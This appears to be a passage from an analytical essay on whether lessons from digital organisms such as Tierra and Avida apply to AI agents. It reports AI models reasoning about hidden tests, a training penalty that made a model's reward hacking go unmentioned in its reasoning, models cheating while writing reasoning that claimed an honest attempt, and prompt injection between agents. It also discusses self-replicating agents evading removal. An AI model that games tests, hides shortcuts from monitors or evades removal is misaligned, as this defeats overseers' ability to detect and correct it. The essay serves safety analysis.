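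The two sides also disagree about openly available models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller's group thinks this looks more like ecology than breeding, since some users will select for virality, evasion of filters or offensive ability. Boudry replies that dogs had thousands of breeders too, and that the breeders' varied preferences made dogs less likely to all become alike. He regards selection by criminals as breeding with bad aims.

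Variety offers little protection if a single lineage is enough to do damage. For example, if each of 10,000 independent breeders had a one-in-1,000 chance (both numbers are invented) of producing an agent that can spread by itself, at least one of them would almost certainly produce one.

Human control of copying is still the biggest difference from Tierra, and for now it is the difference that most weakens the argument. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that was excellent at spreading by itself would gain no advantage, because an outside program picks the parents. Ofria could delete any organism in Avida, but those that passed his filter copied themselves, and copying speed rose. People have much more control when they or their programs make every copy than when they only inspect agents that copy themselves.

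*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) points out another limit on breeding. People can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For instance, a model that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests.

Müller and colleagues argue that policy should follow the worst case within the range of expert opinion, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. This argument supports caution but doesn't show that uncontrolled evolution is close. They acknowledge that the self-copying seen in AI systems so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

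### Few and costly generations

Avida's populations ran for thousands of generations, but the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for only 80 rounds. Training one modified copy of a small pre-trained model took days. Large models go through too few generations for blind mutation to achieve much, which weakens the argument from digital organisms to AI agents.

Other kinds of replicator need much less computation. Changing an agent's instructions, for example, takes almost none. Hintze warns that a tiny self-copying model selected to exploit a security weakness is "within reach", but he thinks large models are not developing in this direction.

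Counting model generations also understates how much selection takes place, because training makes rewarded behaviour more likely over many small updates within one model. A behaviour can therefore adapt to a test long before the model has a successor.

### Shared resources

AI agents may share processors, money and accounts, but a parasite like Tierra's also needs to run another program's copying code in place of its own, which operating systems normally prevent.

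Agents have a different weakness because they act on the text they read. An agent may follow instructions hidden in another agent's message, an attack called prompt injection. The sender can then use the receiving agent's model, tools and accounts. This resembles hyperparasitism in Tierra, in which a host took over the processor of a parasite that ran its code.

Agents made of text files would also need far fewer resources because they wouldn't carry a model. They would be exploiting the owner if they used someone else's model through stolen accounts, but not if they paid for access. So the conditions for parasitism could exist among AI agents, though nobody has yet observed such a population. Exploitation might fail to spread, as stealing did in most of the *Tapes Together Strong* experiments.

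The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research claims more broadly that an efficient self-copying system will sooner or later divert resources people need to survive. This would be competition rather than parasitism, so the system wouldn't need access to anyone's code. But the claim holds only if the copies keep multiplying until resources run short and nobody stops them first.

### If people lose control of the copying

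Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while people control reproduction. Boudry supports measures against self-replicating AI and finds it plausible that someone will eventually release one, by accident or on purpose. Müller's group warns that trying to remove it would favour the variants that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, and therefore wants human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

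Imperfect control can work, however, if it keeps finding copies. Suppose the agents multiply by a factor g in each round and defenders then remove a share d of them. Their numbers fall if:

g(1 − d) < 1

If the agents doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove about 21% of them each day to stop the population from growing. The share they manage to remove may fall as the agents evolve.

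The method that finally worked in Avida was tracking lineages. Rana and Singh propose that AI developers similarly keep lineage records of prompts, memories and merged models, and sign each variant of an agent so that they can revoke it. This would help with copies made by developers who cooperate, but a copy made secretly on a stolen server would have no record.

Boudry expects a continuing arms race, as with computer viruses, and points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with computer viruses is limited because people have designed the new ones, including those that alter their own code to avoid detection. A population of agents that redesigned themselves could change without waiting for a person to redesign them.

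Whether hosts survive also depends on what the parasite needs. Tierra's first parasite, 0045aaa, declined when hosts became scarce, but hyperparasites could reproduce alone and drove parasites to extinction. AI agents depend on people for electricity and working computers, so for now they are closer to 0045aaa. Boudry's argument would weaken if agents no longer needed people for these things.

### Reasoning about the test

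Ofria's organisms could not evade his test until the right mutations occurred, but an AI agent may simply work out that it is being tested. OpenAI has published examples of models doing this. In one, a model working on an impossible coding task considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer. In another, a model told not to write code considers whether anyone would know if it did. It concludes that they would, because they can see the code it runs, and decides to obey.

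This ability strengthens the lesson about tests, because a single agent can evade a test without offspring, mutation or selection. It can also lead an agent to comply, as in OpenAI's second example. The written reasoning gives testers a kind of evidence that Ofria never had, provided it reflects what the model is doing.

Müller and colleagues worry that deception would give AI systems leverage over humans. Boudry thinks it is too early to call language models deceptive, because a model trained on human writing will produce deceptive text wherever that fits the story. He adds that a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Which explanation is correct makes little difference to someone relying on a test, because Ofria's test failed even though his organisms had no intentions.

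### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a similar failure at Google. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

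Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common over the same period.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those mentioned in the model's output fell only from 89 to about 80, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

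Google analysed an existing run rather than a planned experiment. But in a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in what the model wrote. The comparison is weaker evidence about why shortcuts became more common, since training can encourage them even without such a penalty.

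Training in this run only adjusted the weights of one model, so nothing copied itself. The result resembles Ofria's because in both cases the trait was still advantageous, the penalty depended on a sign of the trait, and the trait could exist without that sign. The lesson about filters therefore also applies to AI systems that have no descendants.

A model's written reasoning can also become misleading even when training doesn't penalize shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models with a penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. The models learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, possibly because openly planning to cheat would have drifted further from the original models' writing and incurred a larger penalty.

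*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so developers can evidently reduce the behaviour. Given Google's result, though, such measurements are more convincing if they rely on what the models did rather than what they wrote about it.

### Which lessons carry over

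These lessons hold for AI agents, including those that never copy themselves:

- A penalty on the visible sign of a useful trait can favour hiding the sign. This happened to Ofria's organisms through mutation and to Google's model through training.
- A flawed score becomes more harmful as the search for high scores improves. Designed changes make this problem worse.
- Complete control over the computer does not guarantee control over what evolves on it, as Ofria found.

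Others hold only under certain conditions:

- Parasites can evolve if agents can use one another's means of copying and save something by doing so. Agents that act on messages from strangers come closest to meeting these conditions.
- A single test cannot hold back a variant with a lasting advantage if its copies multiply without further testing. A company that makes all the copies can keep testing them and withdraw the model.
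- Attempts to remove agents will favour the ones that evade removal if some survive and pass on what helped them.
- Traits that selection ignores will decay if copying changes them and nobody checks. In a lineage of capable agents, this could affect their safety training.
- Mutational meltdown threatens lineages whose weights or code change at random. Agents that test each change and discard the harmful ones can avoid it.
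- Complex abilities need useful intermediate steps if they evolve through small, blind changes. A designer can add several parts at once.

Some conclusions do not carry over:

- Self-copying does not by itself lead to evolution, because exact copies do not vary.
- Competition does not always favour selfish agents. Tierra's rules made exploitation pay, whereas developers and customers can reward cooperation.
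- The number of generations that digital organisms needed is no guide to how fast AI agents will change. Designed changes can take far fewer, and training can alter behaviour within one generation.
- The plateau in Tierra does not imply a limit for AI. Its organisms began with 80 instructions in a very simple environment, while language models begin with knowledge from trillions of words and can work on almost anything people do with computers.
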